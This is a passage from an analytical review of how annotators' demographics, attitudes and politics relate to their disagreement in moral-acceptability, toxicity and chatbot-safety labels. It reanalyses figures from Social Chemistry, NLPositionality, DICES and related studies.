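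Forbes and colleagues regressed the labels for the same 400 rules on eight annotator traits, controlling for the rule or action. Women forecast more agreement than men did, as did people in cities, in Democratic-leaning states and in larger households. The largest coefficient was 0.104 per standard deviation, for gender, when annotators forecast agreement with the judgment of the action. That puts women about a fifth of a step above men on the five-step scale. On social judgment, the only statistically significant coefficient was 0.025, for education. Traits should have little effect on that scale if annotators follow the instruction to transcribe.

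These associations are small and may not be reliable. Forbes and colleagues do not mention an intercept for each annotator. Without such an intercept, two or three women with unusually high forecasts could make a gender difference look well established.

### Ten tasks and one election

A regression coefficient shows how far apart two groups are on average, but not how much of the variation in ratings the groups account for. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, estimated that share for ten labelling tasks with disaggregated labels and recorded traits. They fitted the same kind of model to each:

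yᵢⱼ = β₀ + βzⱼ + uᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here yᵢⱼ is annotator *j*'s rating of text *i*, zⱼ stands for the annotator's recorded traits, and uᵢ is a random intercept for the text. Everything else goes into the residual eᵢⱼ, including any severity that the traits do not predict. If T, U and E are the variances of the trait, text and residual terms, then

marginal R² = T / (T + U + E)

conditional R² = (T + U) / (T + U + E)

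Hu and Collier analyzed Social Chemistry's acceptability ratings for 9,740 texts, with an average of 6.1 annotators per text. Annotator traits explained about 10% of the variance in ratings (marginal R² = 0.097). Traits and texts together explained about 43% (conditional R² = 0.432), so the texts accounted for about a third of the variance.

Hu and Collier also analysed a second set of ratings, from *NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023). *NLPositionality* put 300 actions from Social Chemistry on LabintheWild, a website where volunteers take part in experiments to learn about themselves. Volunteers saw only the action, such as "Telling a woman what to do", and gave their own ethical opinion of it on the five-step scale. The project's participants came from 87 countries. In the version Hu and Collier used, 291 actions had about 50 annotators each. The marginal R² was 0.005 and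 the conditional R² was 0.513.

Both marginal figures understate the role of traits in disagreement, because their denominator includes the differences between texts. Removing the text share leaves T / (T + E), or the marginal R² divided by one minus the text share. This is 0.097 / 0.665, or about 15%, for Social Chemistry and 0.005 / 0.492, or about 1%, for the volunteers' ratings. Hu and Collier do not calculate these shares, but the two R² values are enough to derive them. The last column of the table gives the shares for all ten tasks. Two of the toxicity datasets, by Sap and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues, include some of the annotators' attitudes as well as their demographics.

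| Task and dataset | Annotators per text | Marginal R² | Conditional R² | Traits' share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptability, Social Chemistry | 6.1 | 0.097 | 0.432 | 15% |
| Acceptability, NLPositionality | 50.2 | 0.005 | 0.513 | 1% |
| Toxicity, Kumar and colleagues | 5.1 | 0.106 | 0.349 | 14% |
| Toxicity, Sap and colleagues | 5.5 | 0.045 | 0.611 | 10% |
| Toxicity, NLPositionality | 29.6 | 0.017 | 0.432 | 3% |
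| Social bias in posts, SBIC | 3.2 | 0.031 | 0.758 | 11% |
| Offensiveness, POPQUORN | 8.7 | 0.029 | 0.319 | 4% |
| Politeness of emails, POPQUORN | 6.7 | 0.014 | 0.454 | 3% |
| Irony, EPIC | 4.7 | 0.091 | 0.289 | 11% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 4.2 | 0.036 | 0.329 | 5% |

In SBIC, annotator traits explain 3% of the variance in ratings but 11% of the disagreement, because annotators mostly agree about which posts are bad and disagreement is therefore a small part of the variance. Traits explain no more than 15% of the disagreement in any task, so correcting the denominator from total variance to disagreement does not overturn Hu and Collier's conclusion that recorded traits explain little.

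For comparison, a regression used demographics, attitudes and behaviour to predict how 2,728 Americans voted in the 2012 presidential election. These traits explained 71.9% of the variance. Everyone answered the same question, so all of the variance is disagreement between respondents rather than differences between texts. The result is therefore comparable with the last column of the table, where the figure for Social Chemistry is 15%.

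The vote is an extreme case even among survey questions. In a sample of 600 respondents to the same survey, the share explained by traits was 0.33 for opinions on same-sex marriage and 0.24 for whether gay and lesbian couples should be allowed to adopt. Traits left most of the disagreement unexplained even on these moral questions, where Americans have well-known political and religious differences. Rules about blenders and birthday parties don't divide people by party, so a lower share is to be expected for Social Chemistry.

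Hu and Collier suggest that the unexplained part may come from unrecorded traits, such as personality, complex moral beliefs and life experience. Some of it probably does, but the unexplained part also includes occasion noise, slips and different readings of an ambiguous text.

### Why the two acceptability figures differ

Traits explain 15% of the disagreement among American crowd workers but only 1% among volunteers from dozens of countries, even though the actions come from the same corpus and a more varied group should show larger group effects. The difference may come from the tasks, since the volunteers gave their own opinions while the crowd workers were supposed to transcribe a rule's verdict. Disagreement on the Social Chemistry scale may therefore be mostly about language, such as whether "rude" means bad or very bad and whether "understandable" means OK or good. A text share of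 0.335 is low for a transcription task, which suggests that annotators read such words very differently or that some gave their own opinions anyway. In either case, the 15% is weak evidence about how traits relate to moral views.

The small number of crowd workers is an even bigger problem. Forbes and colleagues report that 137 people took part in their tasks. The 400 rules with 50 labels each were labelled by 100 annotators, and *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* reports that none of these annotators worked on the rules with five labels each. If all three statements are right, at most 37 people labelled the five-label rules, and most of Hu and Collier's sample must come from those rules.

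With so few people, traits can stand in for individuals. If the only divorced man in the workforce is also its harshest annotator, the regression will associate divorce with harshness. Hu and Collier describe the Social Chemistry traits only as basic demographics. If they used the nine traits that Galarnyk and colleagues list, with one term for each category of a trait beyond the first, the model would have 25 trait terms. On average, 25 random variables would account for about a quarter (25/99) of the differences in severity among 100 people, but nearly 70% (25/36) among 37 people. If severity made up 15% of the variance in ratings, random traits could therefore produce a marginal R² of about 0.10 with 37 people, which matches Hu and Collier's result.

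By this calculation, the Social Chemistry result would not be surprising if traits had no effect, though that doesn't prove it is a coincidence. Chance is much less of a problem in the volunteer data, because Santy and colleagues had 612 participants for the acceptability task when they published. The regression on the 400 rules also suggests a small effect. On the same acceptability scale, with 100 annotators, Forbes and colleagues found one significant coefficient of 0.025. Eight coefficients of that size would explain less than 1% of the variance.

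Hu and Collier tried adding a random intercept for each annotator. They report that the trait estimates were very similar, and they left the term out. This offers some reassurance that a few people with very many ratings did not determine the estimates. But adding the term could leave the coefficient for divorce in the example unchanged while greatly increasing its uncertainty. They do not report the uncertainty or the R² values from this version. A better test would be to predict ratings from annotators whose ratings were not used to fit the model, since a coincidence in one workforce is unlikely to recur in another.

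Chen and colleagues also found little effect of traits in their experiment with r/AmItheAsshole dilemmas, which had far more participants. Adding sex or nationality to a model of participants' responses improved the fit very slightly, and adding a set of variables that included age made the fit slightly worse.

### Large gaps between small groups

R² can be low even when groups judge differently, because a small group adds little to the total variance. The variance that a group adds is p(1−p)d², where p is its share of the annotators and d is the gap between its average and everyone else's. If two groups of equal size are one step apart on the scale, the gap adds 0.25 to the variance. If one of the groups makes up only 2% of annotators, as Black annotators did on the 400 rules, the same gap adds 0.02. R² therefore measures how much traits mattered among the annotators recruited for the dataset,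 and it could be different for another set of annotators.

Annotators' traits can account for little of the variance in labels even when one trait is strongly associated with the label. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) reports that differences between tweets made up 92% of the variance in sexism labels, while annotators' traits and residual error together made up the other 8%. Yet annotators from Africa were far less likely than the comparison group to call a tweet sexist, with an odds ratio of 0.06. At that ratio, if the comparison group had a 50% chance of calling a tweet sexist, an annotator from Africa would have about a 6% chance.

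### Effects that cancel across items

Hu and Collier's model also gives each trait the same effect for all texts, so it misses effects that cancel out across texts, as when Christians judge some actions more leniently and others more harshly.

Santy and colleagues give examples of actions that divide groups, rated from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good). Christians rated "Going to church to practice your religion" 1.33 on average, compared with 0.05 for people with no religion. Women rated "Telling a woman what to do" −1.33 on average, compared with −0.38 for men. Participants aged 10 to 20 rated questioning one's sexual orientation at 0.88, while those aged 30 to 50 all rated it 0, which suggests that only a few people in that age group rated it. Santy and colleagues picked these examples because they show disagreement, so the examples indicate that polarised items may exist in the corpus but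 not how common they are.

Santy and colleagues averaged each group's ratings of each action and correlated these averages with the original Social Chemistry labels. This complements the regression because the correlation doesn't change if a group is harsher by the same amount on every action. It falls only if the group orders or spaces the actions differently. The correlation was 0.76 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.54 for those from countries the World Values Survey classes as African-Islamic, and 0.45 for Latin Americans. Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset best matches the views of white, college-educated and younger people from English-speaking countries.

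But the groups also differ greatly in size. People from English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 ratings, or about 28 per action, while those from African-Islamic countries supplied 316, or about one per action. Averages based on fewer ratings contain more random variation, which lowers correlations. If about half of the variance in single ratings comes from differences between actions, as Hu and Collier's figures imply, a group that shared the English-speaking participants' views exactly but gave only one rating per action would have an expected correlation of about 0.55. The African-Islamic group's correlation is almost exactly that. The Latin American figure is somewhat lower, but participants from Confucian countries reached 0.75 with fewer than two ratings per action. The low correlations therefore aren't enough to show that a group has different moral views.

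Agreement within groups is a better guide to how much the interactions matter. If people of different religions ordered the actions very differently, people of the same religion would agree with one another much more than the whole pool does. The expected alpha for the whole pool is roughly 0.508, which is Hu and Collier's text share. Alpha was 0.50 among Christians, 0.48 among people with a college education, and between 0.44 and 0.51 in the age groups from 10 to 60, so grouping people by one of these traits at a time hardly reduced their disagreement. Some smaller groups differed more. Alpha was 0.75 among Hindus and 0.20 among people from African-Islamic countries, who disagreed with one another more than the pool did rather than sharing a group view.

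Two features of the study affect how far its results can be taken. After each action, participants saw how others from their country had answered, which could have made answers within a country more alike and differences between countries look larger. Santy and colleagues also chose only actions that Social Chemistry annotators had marked as controversial. Participants' average answers still differed widely between actions, so people evidently agreed about many of them. For most rules, the "controversial" label is one worker's guess about public opinion, and it does not seem to identify hard items reliably.

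### Predicting disagreement from the text

If disagreement is concentrated in identifiable items, a program should be able to predict from a rule's text how much annotators will disagree about it. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, tested this on Social Chemistry and four other datasets. For Social Chemistry, they used the anticipated agreement question, so they were predicting disagreement among annotators' forecasts of how many people would agree with a rule. They measured disagreement as the share of annotators who did not choose the most popular answer. On the rule that it is okay to have an abortion, three of five annotators chose "controversial", one thought that few people would agree, and one called it a common belief, so the disagreement score is 0.4.

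Nearly every rule had some disagreement by this standard. In one test, Wan and colleagues trained a language model, RoBERTa, to predict only whether annotators disagreed about a rule. It predicted no disagreement for every rule, and its error of 0.905 implies that it was wrong for about nine rules in ten. This is not very surprising with five options and five annotators, since four choices of "over 90%" and one of "75–90%" count as disagreement.

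Predicting the degree of disagreement worked better. Wan and colleagues then added the annotators' gender, age, race and education to the text in two ways. In the group version, they listed all five annotators' traits next to the rule. In the personal version, they made five copies of each rule, each with one annotator's traits and all with the same disagreement score.

| Input for Social Chemistry | F1 (higher is better) | Squared error (lower is better) |
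|---|---|---|
| Text only | 52.3 | 0.056 |
| Text and all annotators' traits | 14.6–16.9 | 0.065–0.073 |
| Text and one annotator's traits | 48.8–50.7 | 0.009 |
| One annotator's traits only | 14.0 | 0.134 |

The ranges cover two ways of phrasing the traits, a group version and a personal version. Wan and colleagues conclude that knowing annotators' demographics helps predict disagreement, and the fall in error from 0.056 to 0.009 seems to support this. But the group version, which contains all the information about who judged the rule, did worse than the text alone. The personal version contains less of this information, so it should not do better than the group version if traits are what matter.

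The repeated texts are a more likely explanation. Wan and colleagues remark that the personal version may work as a form of oversampling. If copies of the same rule were in both the training and test data, the model could have memorized the rule's score. Their results with single traits fit this explanation. Adding only race lowered the error to 0.009, the same as adding all the traits. But 89% of the workers on Social Chemistry were white, so race could provide very little information about which rules divide people.

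Wan and colleagues also used the trained model to predict whether disagreement would change with different annotators. They combined 600 rules with 140 invented annotator profiles, covering four genders, seven ethnic categories and five age ranges. For most Social Chemistry rules, the predicted disagreement hardly changed across profiles, which they interpret as a sign that the disagreement comes from the text. Exceptions included the rule that it is understandable to want to spend holidays with family, for which the model predicted almost no disagreement although the actual annotators had disagreed.

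The simulation reflects only what the model learned from a mostly white workforce whose members Forbes and colleagues record as either men or women, so the model had little or no basis for predicting how people with many of the 140 profiles would answer. We would also expect stable predictions from a model that had memorised the rules and ignored the profiles. A fairer test of whether traits help would compare predictions with and without traits on rules absent from the training data, where the model could not rely on memory.

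## DICES: chatbot safety judged by a balanced pool of annotators

In one conversation in DICES, a collection of chatbot exchanges with safety ratings, a user says "let's look for the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the user gets back. Of the 104 U.S. annotators who judged this reply, 61 called it unsafe, 35 called it safe and eight were unsure. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) report that 36% of White annotators and 70% of Black annotators called it unsafe. They suggest that generations of racist violence have made Black Americans more sensitive to talk of lynching.

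Even on a panel this large, the split could be due to chance. If White and Black annotators were equally likely to object to the reply, a gap at least this wide would appear about one time in 50, and this example was chosen from 350 conversations. The explanation is plausible, but better evidence about race has to come from analyzing many conversations together.

Race also explains only a small part of the disagreement about this reply. Nine of the 25 White annotators, 16 of the 23 Black annotators and 36 of the other 56 called it unsafe. If we code "unsafe" as 1 and any other answer as 0, differences between these three groups account for only about 7% of the variance. Although the share who called it unsafe was 34 points higher among Black annotators than among White annotators, there was still a lot of disagreement within each group.

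### Two sets of conversations

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) presents two sets of conversations, named after their sizes. Both come from a corpus of 8,000 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an undesirable or unsafe reply. Each conversation has at most five turns, and annotators judged only the chatbot's last reply.

| | DICES-350 | DICES-990 |
|---|---|---|
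| Conversations | 350 | 990 |
| Annotators recruited | 123 | 173 |
| Annotators removed | 19 | 13 |
| Judgments per conversation | 104 | 60 to 70 |
| Annotators' country | United States | United States and India |
| Safety questions | 16 | 24 |
| Traits balanced in recruitment | Race, age | Country, gender |

All 104 remaining annotators judged every conversation in DICES-350, so if one group calls more replies unsafe than another, it can't be because that group saw worse conversations.

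For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues wanted equal numbers of annotators in 12 groups, formed by crossing four racial categories with three generations. They came close on race, with 25 White, 23 Black, 22 Latine, 21 Asian and 13 multiracial annotators. Age was less balanced, with 49 annotators from Generation Z, 28 millennials and 27 from Generation X or older. The racial balance makes racial differences much easier to detect than in Social Chemistry, where two of the 100 annotators with recorded traits were Black. A gap of a given size between Black annotators and everyone else adds about nine times as much to the variance in DICES-350 as in Social Chemistry.

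The choice of conversations should also make any effect of annotators' race on safety ratings visible. About 22% of the conversations in DICES-350 concern race, 14% politics and 10% gender. Roughly half already had an "unsafe" label when Aroyo and colleagues drew the sample, although experts later rated more than 40% of all the conversations as benign.

Aroyo and colleagues discarded the work of 19 annotators for reasons such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Homan and colleagues add that disagreeing unusually often with other annotators could also trigger a manual check. That check may have removed a few careful people with unusual views, so the published data may slightly understate how much individuals differ.

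### From 16 answers to one verdict

Annotators did not give DICES-350 conversations an overall safety rating. They answered 16 questions about each one: eight on harmful content, four on unfair bias, one on misinformation, one on political affiliation, and two on company policy, such as whether the chatbot had promoted a brand. The possible answers were yes, no and unsure. Aroyo and colleagues then combined each annotator's answers into one verdict:

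- If any answer is yes, the verdict is "unsafe".
- If no answer is yes but at least one is unsure, the verdict is "unsure".
- If every answer is no, the verdict is "safe".

Under this rule, 60% of the verdicts were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure.

The rule hides some disagreements, because one annotator may object to hateful language and another to a false claim, yet both verdicts are "unsafe". It also exaggerates others. Two annotators who both answer no to 15 questions get opposite verdicts if one answers yes to the sixteenth and the other answers no.

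Small differences in caution can add up in the same way. Suppose an annotator has a 1% chance of saying yes to each question about a harmless reply, independently of the other questions. The verdict will be "unsafe" for 15% of harmless replies (1 − 0.99¹⁶). With a 3% chance per question, the figure rises to 39%. Real answers are not independent, so the true effect is probably smaller, but some of the differences in annotator severity in DICES likely come from the rule.

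Trust and safety experts, who also write the guidelines for such work, labelled the same 350 conversations. One expert labelled each conversation, and a pool of five checked the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority label on 34% of conversations, and the experts were usually stricter. On 30% of all conversations, they chose "unsafe" where the crowd majority chose "safe", and the reverse happened on 4%.

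The 34% depends on the use of majority voting and should not be read as the crowd's error rate. Majority voting labels a conversation "safe" even if 45 of 104 annotators consider it unsafe. Only a third of all verdicts were "unsafe", so many conversations must fall short of an "unsafe" majority. A lower threshold, such as a third of the votes, would label more conversations unsafe and might bring the crowd's labels closer to the experts'.

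### Conversations, annotators and the remainder

Homan and colleagues analysed the two sets together, with 101,286 verdicts by 252 annotators. They divided the data into three collection phases. In phases 1 and 2, two largely separate pools of annotators judged the same 990 conversations. Phase 3 is DICES-350.

Their simplest model contains no demographic predictors. It assumes that behind each verdict there is a hidden score for how unsafe the conversation seems to the annotator:

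zᵢⱼ = bᵢ + sⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here bᵢ is the conversation's baseline and sⱼ is the annotator's severity, as in the rating sum, but eᵢⱼ includes the interaction as well as noise. The verdict is "unsafe" if the score exceeds an upper threshold, "safe" if it is below a lower one, and "unsure" in between. A hidden score has no natural unit, so the model fixes the variance of eᵢⱼ at 1.

The paper's appendix gives the spread of the baselines as 2.439 for conversations and 2.329 for annotators. These numbers are exponentials of the standard deviations, so we take logarithms and square the results to get variances.

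| Source | Printed spread | Standard deviation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2.439 | 0.892 | 0.795 | 32% |
| Annotators | 2.329 | 0.845 | 0.715 | 28% |
| Residual | | 1 | 1 | 40% |

Homan and colleagues do not report the shares in the last three columns, which are calculated here from their figures. Their conditional R² provides a check, because in a model without predictors it should equal the combined share of conversations and annotators. The calculation gives 0.602, close to their reported 0.588. Treating the printed spreads as ordinary standard deviations would give 0.92.

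The 32% attributed to conversations reflects agreement among annotators. Of the remaining share, which is disagreement, annotator severity makes up about 42%, and interactions and noise make up the other 58%. Thirteen annotators took part in both phases on the 990 conversations and may have judged some of them twice, but the models don't use any such repeat judgments to estimate occasion noise.

A typical annotator has about a 17% chance of calling a typical conversation unsafe. The chance is 45% for an annotator one standard deviation more severe than average and 4% for an annotator one standard deviation more lenient. The annotator therefore affects a typical label about as much as the conversation does.

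Annotators' agreement on the verdicts is low. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) gives a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.24 for the version of DICES with 123 annotators per conversation. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) reports an agreement score of the same size for harm ratings of AI-generated images by annotators from 30 demographic groups, so low agreement is not limited to chatbot conversations.

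### How much demographics add

Homan and colleagues next added race, gender, age and education to the model. If these traits explained why some annotators are more severe than others, the spread of the annotator baselines should shrink, but it rose slightly, from 2.329 to 2.463. It was 2.246 in a further model with intersections, which are terms that combine race with each of the other traits. The corresponding variances are 0.71 without predictors, 0.81 with demographics and 0.65 with intersections. The lowest variance is only 8% below the original, and the uncertainty ranges overlap.

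This suggests that demographics explain very little. But the first demographic model's marginal R² of 0.281 suggests that the recorded predictors explain more than a quarter of the total variance in verdicts.

Part of the marginal R² of 0.281 comes from the phase of data collection, which is a predictor alongside demographics. Phase 3 contains a larger share of unsafe conversations by design, so differences between sets of conversations contribute to this figure.

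The models also seem to use different rows of the data. Forty-four annotators, about 17% of the total, did not report their race. A model without predictors can include them, but regression software normally drops rows with a missing predictor. The fit scores support this explanation. Homan and colleagues score each model by how well it predicts held-out verdicts and add up the scores, which are negative. The total improves from −56,412 without predictors to −47,374 with demographics, which is 16% closer to zero. Dropping about a sixth of the verdicts would have this effect even if the predictions were no better. The change in annotator spread therefore reflects both adding demographics and losing these annotators.

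The R² values are also inconsistent with the printed spreads. With those spreads, a marginal R² of 0.281 would imply a conditional R² of about 0.72, but the reported value is 0.604. The 0.281 therefore seems an unreliable measure of how much demographics explain.

The coefficients for race give another rough estimate. In the model without intersections, South Asian annotators are 1.12 above White annotators on the hidden scale, and East Asian annotators are 0.64 below them. Weighting each racial group by its number of annotators gives a variance of 0.29 for race, compared with the 0.81 remaining between annotators. Race would then account for about a quarter of the stable differences in severity and 14% of the disagreement.

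Most of this comes from the South Asian group. Phases 1 and 2 recruited annotators in both India and the United States, but the models have no term for country, so part of the apparent effect of race may be a difference between the two countries.

Homan and colleagues conclude that demographics "play a powerful role" in safety ratings. They recommend recruiting annotators from a broad range of backgrounds and, when money is short, having more people judge fewer conversations each. The coefficients support clear differences between some groups, but annotators with the same recorded traits still differ widely in every version of the model. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* also reports a weak demographic signal in DICES, based on a regression predicting ratings from annotators' traits.

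### Race combined with gender and severity of content

Homan and colleagues give most emphasis to their findings about race and gender in combination. The next table uses their coefficients to show the chance that an annotator calls a typical phase 1 conversation unsafe. The calculation assumes a college-educated annotator and leaves out age.

| Annotator's race | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 13% |
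| Black | 6% | 6% |
| Latine | 6% | 9% |
| East Asian | 7% | 2% |
| South Asian | 13% | 34% |

South Asian women are the most severe and East Asian women the most lenient. The model provides fairly strong evidence that the gender gap among East Asian annotators differs from the one among White annotators. The evidence is weaker for South Asian annotators, where the 95% interval for the difference just includes zero. There were only 24 East Asian annotators, men and women combined, so the 2% comes from a small number of women.

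The model without intersections, which averages over gender, education and phase, shows clear differences for both East Asian and South Asian annotators. The paper states that race matters only in combination with other traits, because the race coefficients are mostly uncertain in the model with intersections. But those coefficients compare racial groups only among college-educated men in phase 1, the model's reference categories.

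Race might also affect how strongly annotators react to worse content, which would be an interaction between annotator and item. South Asian annotators had an 11% chance of calling a conversation unsafe in phase 1 and a 63% chance in phase 3, compared with 7% and 13% for White annotators. Homan and colleagues suggest that annotators of colour are more sensitive to the harsher conversations in phase 3. However, phase 3 used a shorter list of questions and only American annotators, and the two phases mostly involved different people. The increase may partly reflect differences between the South Asian annotators in each phase.

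A better test uses the experts' ratings of how harmful each conversation is, because the same annotators judged both benign and extreme ones. In this test, only the Indigenous annotators, of whom there were only ten, clearly differed from White annotators. The Indigenous annotators' chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, an increase of 33 percentage points, compared with 11 points for White annotators.

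The same models suggest that differences in sensitivity to harmful content are mostly individual rather than racial. When Homan and colleagues gave each annotator a separate sensitivity, the predictive score improved by 39 points. When they instead added all the combinations of race with gender, age, education and harmfulness, it improved by 6 points. This comparison somewhat understates the role of race, because the annotator baselines already cover any effect that race has on overall severity.

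### Agreement within and across groups

A group can have the same average rating as everyone else and still object to different conversations. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023), written by largely the same team that built DICES, presents a method for detecting this.

The method starts by measuring agreement within a group, for example among Latine annotators, using Krippendorff's alpha. It then measures agreement across groups with a similar statistic that compares each member of the group with annotators outside it. The result is a ratio:

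group association = within-group agreement / cross-group agreement

A ratio of 1 means that annotators agree with members of their own group about as much as with outsiders. A ratio above 1 suggests a shared group perspective. If the ratio is below 1, members agree with outsiders more than with each other, so group membership is a poor predictor of their judgments.

Some groups will have high or low ratios by chance. To find out how often, Prabhakaran and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the demographic profiles among the annotators at random, recalculating the ratios each time. Each annotator's 350 verdicts stay together in every shuffle. This matters because one very strict annotator can influence a small group's result on every conversation. An observed ratio counts as significant if few of the shuffled ratios are as extreme.

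They applied the method to DICES-350 and to offensiveness ratings from 21 countries. For DICES-350, they calculated 20 ratios, covering age, gender and race separately and each combination of race and gender. The table lists the six that were significant before any correction for the number of tests.

| Group | Within-group agreement | Cross-group agreement | Ratio | Significant after correction |
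|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 | Yes |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 | No |
| All Latine annotators | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 | No |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 | No |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 | No |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 | No |

No age group and neither gender had a significant ratio on its own. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that recruiters should prioritize racial and gender diversity for this task and that age may matter less.

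Six of the 20 ratios are significant, which is more than chance would usually produce. But each p-value counts only the shuffled ratios on the same side as the observed one, so a group with no real difference would have a p-value below 0.05 about one time in ten. We should therefore expect about two significant ratios by chance, rather than one. Only the ratio for White men remains significant after correction.

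Only nine of the annotators were White men. They answered "safe" about three times as often as "unsafe", compared with about twice as often in the whole pool, and Prabhakaran and colleagues attribute their high agreement to this. The group therefore stands out at least partly because it was more lenient.

The low ratio for Asian women, also a group of nine, may result from the racial categories. DICES-350 has a single category for Asian annotators, but Homan and colleagues separate South Asian from East Asian women and find that their ratings lean in opposite directions. If the nine women include both groups, we would expect them to disagree with one another. A recruiter who filled the "Asian" quota without distinguishing the two groups could get quite different labels depending on which women signed up.

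### Why age matters in one analysis and not in the other

In Homan and colleagues' models, age is one of the most reliable predictors. Its coefficient is negative on a hidden scale that runs from safe to unsafe, so older annotators reported less unsafe content. The estimated difference between Generation Z and the oldest group is about 0.57 on this scale, which would reduce a 25% chance of calling a conversation unsafe to about 11%. The paper describes the direction inconsistently, stating in one place that older annotators gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger annotators were more likely to choose "unsafe".

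Prabhakaran and colleagues found no significant effect of age because they measured something else. Suppose half of the conversations are mild and half are harsh. Older annotators call the mild ones unsafe 10% of the time and the harsh ones 50%. For younger annotators, the rates are 20% and 60%.

| | Mild conversations | Harsh conversations | Average | Agreement within group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
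| Older annotators | 10% | 50% | 30% | 0.19 | 1.10 |
| Younger annotators | 20% | 60% | 40% | 0.17 | 0.96 |

A regression would show that younger annotators are clearly more severe. But agreement across the two groups is 0.17, about the same as within them, so both ratios are close to 1. A constant gap between the groups raises both the observed and the expected disagreement, so most of its effect cancels out.

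If younger annotators instead called the mild conversations unsafe 50% of the time and the harsh ones 10% of the time, both groups would average 30%. A regression on averages alone would show no effect of age, but agreement across the groups would fall to −0.19. In the rating sum, Homan and colleagues' age coefficient measures a group effect on severity, while the GRASP ratio mainly responds to interactions between groups and conversations. Age could well affect severity in DICES without interacting much with the conversations.

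An average effect is a poor guide to single conversations. In the lynching exchange, 67% of the oldest group called the reply unsafe, compared with 55% of Generation Z, which is the opposite of the general pattern.

Differences in the data may also contribute. Homan and colleagues used all three phases, while the GRASP analysis covered only DICES-350, which had less than half as many annotators. The GRASP paper's breakdown of these annotators lists 42 from Generation X or older, but Aroyo and colleagues recruited only 31. If the analysis used the same age groups as the breakdown, some annotators were in the wrong group, which could have hidden a real difference.

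Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found a similar contrast between the two sets when they analysed only the answers about unfair bias. Their method compares how polarised ratings are within a demographic group and within random groups of the same size, on a scale from −1 to 1. In DICES-990, they found significant scores for some groups by age, gender, education and race. In DICES-350, only Black and Asian annotators had significant scores. Race contributed most in both sets, but all the effects were small, at most 0.07 in DICES-350 and 0.13 in DICES-990. Their formula and their explanation give opposite meanings to a positive score, so the direction of the effects is unclear.

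They also form new random groups for every conversation, whereas GRASP keeps each annotator's verdicts together. A few consistently unusual annotators could therefore produce a significant score for their whole group, so the many significant traits in DICES-990 are weaker evidence than the single GRASP ratio that remained significant after correction.

### Politics and religion

DICES does not record its annotators' politics or religion. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models can simulate people's answers, lists country, age, gender and education as the traits available for DICES-990. Annotators were also asked about their race and sexual orientation in an optional survey. The safety question on political affiliation is about the chatbot's reply, not the annotator.

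Liberals and conservatives may well have disagreed about the 14% of DICES-350 conversations that concern politics, but nobody can check this with the published data. In the models, the difference would be included in individual annotators' baselines if conservatives were more lenient on every topic, and in the residual if they were more lenient only on certain topics.

The annotator share in Homan and colleagues' simplest model is about 42% of the disagreement, and it includes every stable difference in severity, whatever the cause. Politics, religion and all other traits together therefore can't explain more than that by making annotators stricter or more lenient overall. To explain more, they would have to affect which conversations people object to.

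## Politics, religion and identity in ratings of toxic and hateful posts

DICES contains no data on its annotators' politics or religion, but several studies of offensive social media posts collected such data. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked American annotators whether they were liberal or conservative, and what they thought about race, free speech and tradition. They compared the answers with the annotators' ratings of posts that express prejudice against Black people, posts in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and posts with swear words.

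### Politics and three kinds of post

In the first of two studies, 641 annotators rated the same 15 posts, five of each kind. The writer of one anti-Black post says they don't like Black doctors and calls this a preference. One vulgar post is a complaint about mosquito bites. Sap and colleagues asked annotators how racist and how offensive each post was. The offensiveness score averages how offensive the post seemed to the annotator and how offensive they thought it could seem to anyone, so it partly measures annotators' predictions of other people's reactions.

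After rating the posts, annotators answered questions about seven attitudes. The questions on racist beliefs, for example, come from a published scale and ask whether racial minorities are too demanding in their push for equal rights. The table shows how strongly each trait correlates with annotators' average rating of each kind of post. A dash means the correlation was not significant.

| Annotator's trait | Anti-Black posts, "racist" | Anti-Black posts, "offensive" | African American English, "racist" | Vulgar posts, "offensive" |
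|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.57 | −0.51 | 0.09 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.53 | 0.45 | – | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.47 | −0.39 | – | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.44 | −0.37 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Altruism | 0.44 | 0.38 | – | – |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 | – | – |
| Traditionalism | −0.24 | −0.21 | – | 0.25 |
| Insistence on correct English | −0.17 | −0.15 | – | 0.11 |

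More conservative annotators rated anti-Black posts as less racist and rated vulgar posts as more offensive. They also rated posts in African American English as slightly more racist, though this correlation narrowly missed significance. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variance in annotators' average ratings that is associated with politics: 19% for the racism of anti-Black posts, 3% for the offensiveness of vulgar posts, and less than 1% for the racism of posts in African American English. The shares would be lower for single ratings, which contain more noise than an average over five posts.

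Politics seems to be a proxy for more specific beliefs. Conservatism and racist beliefs had a correlation of 0.70. A rough calculation that accounts for this overlap suggests that politics would have a correlation of only about −0.06 with racism ratings of anti-Black posts among annotators with the same score for racist beliefs. Racist beliefs would still have a correlation of −0.41 with these ratings among annotators with the same politics. Similarly, traditionalism would have a correlation of 0.19 with ratings of vulgar posts among people with the same politics, while politics would have a correlation of 0.05 among equally traditional people.

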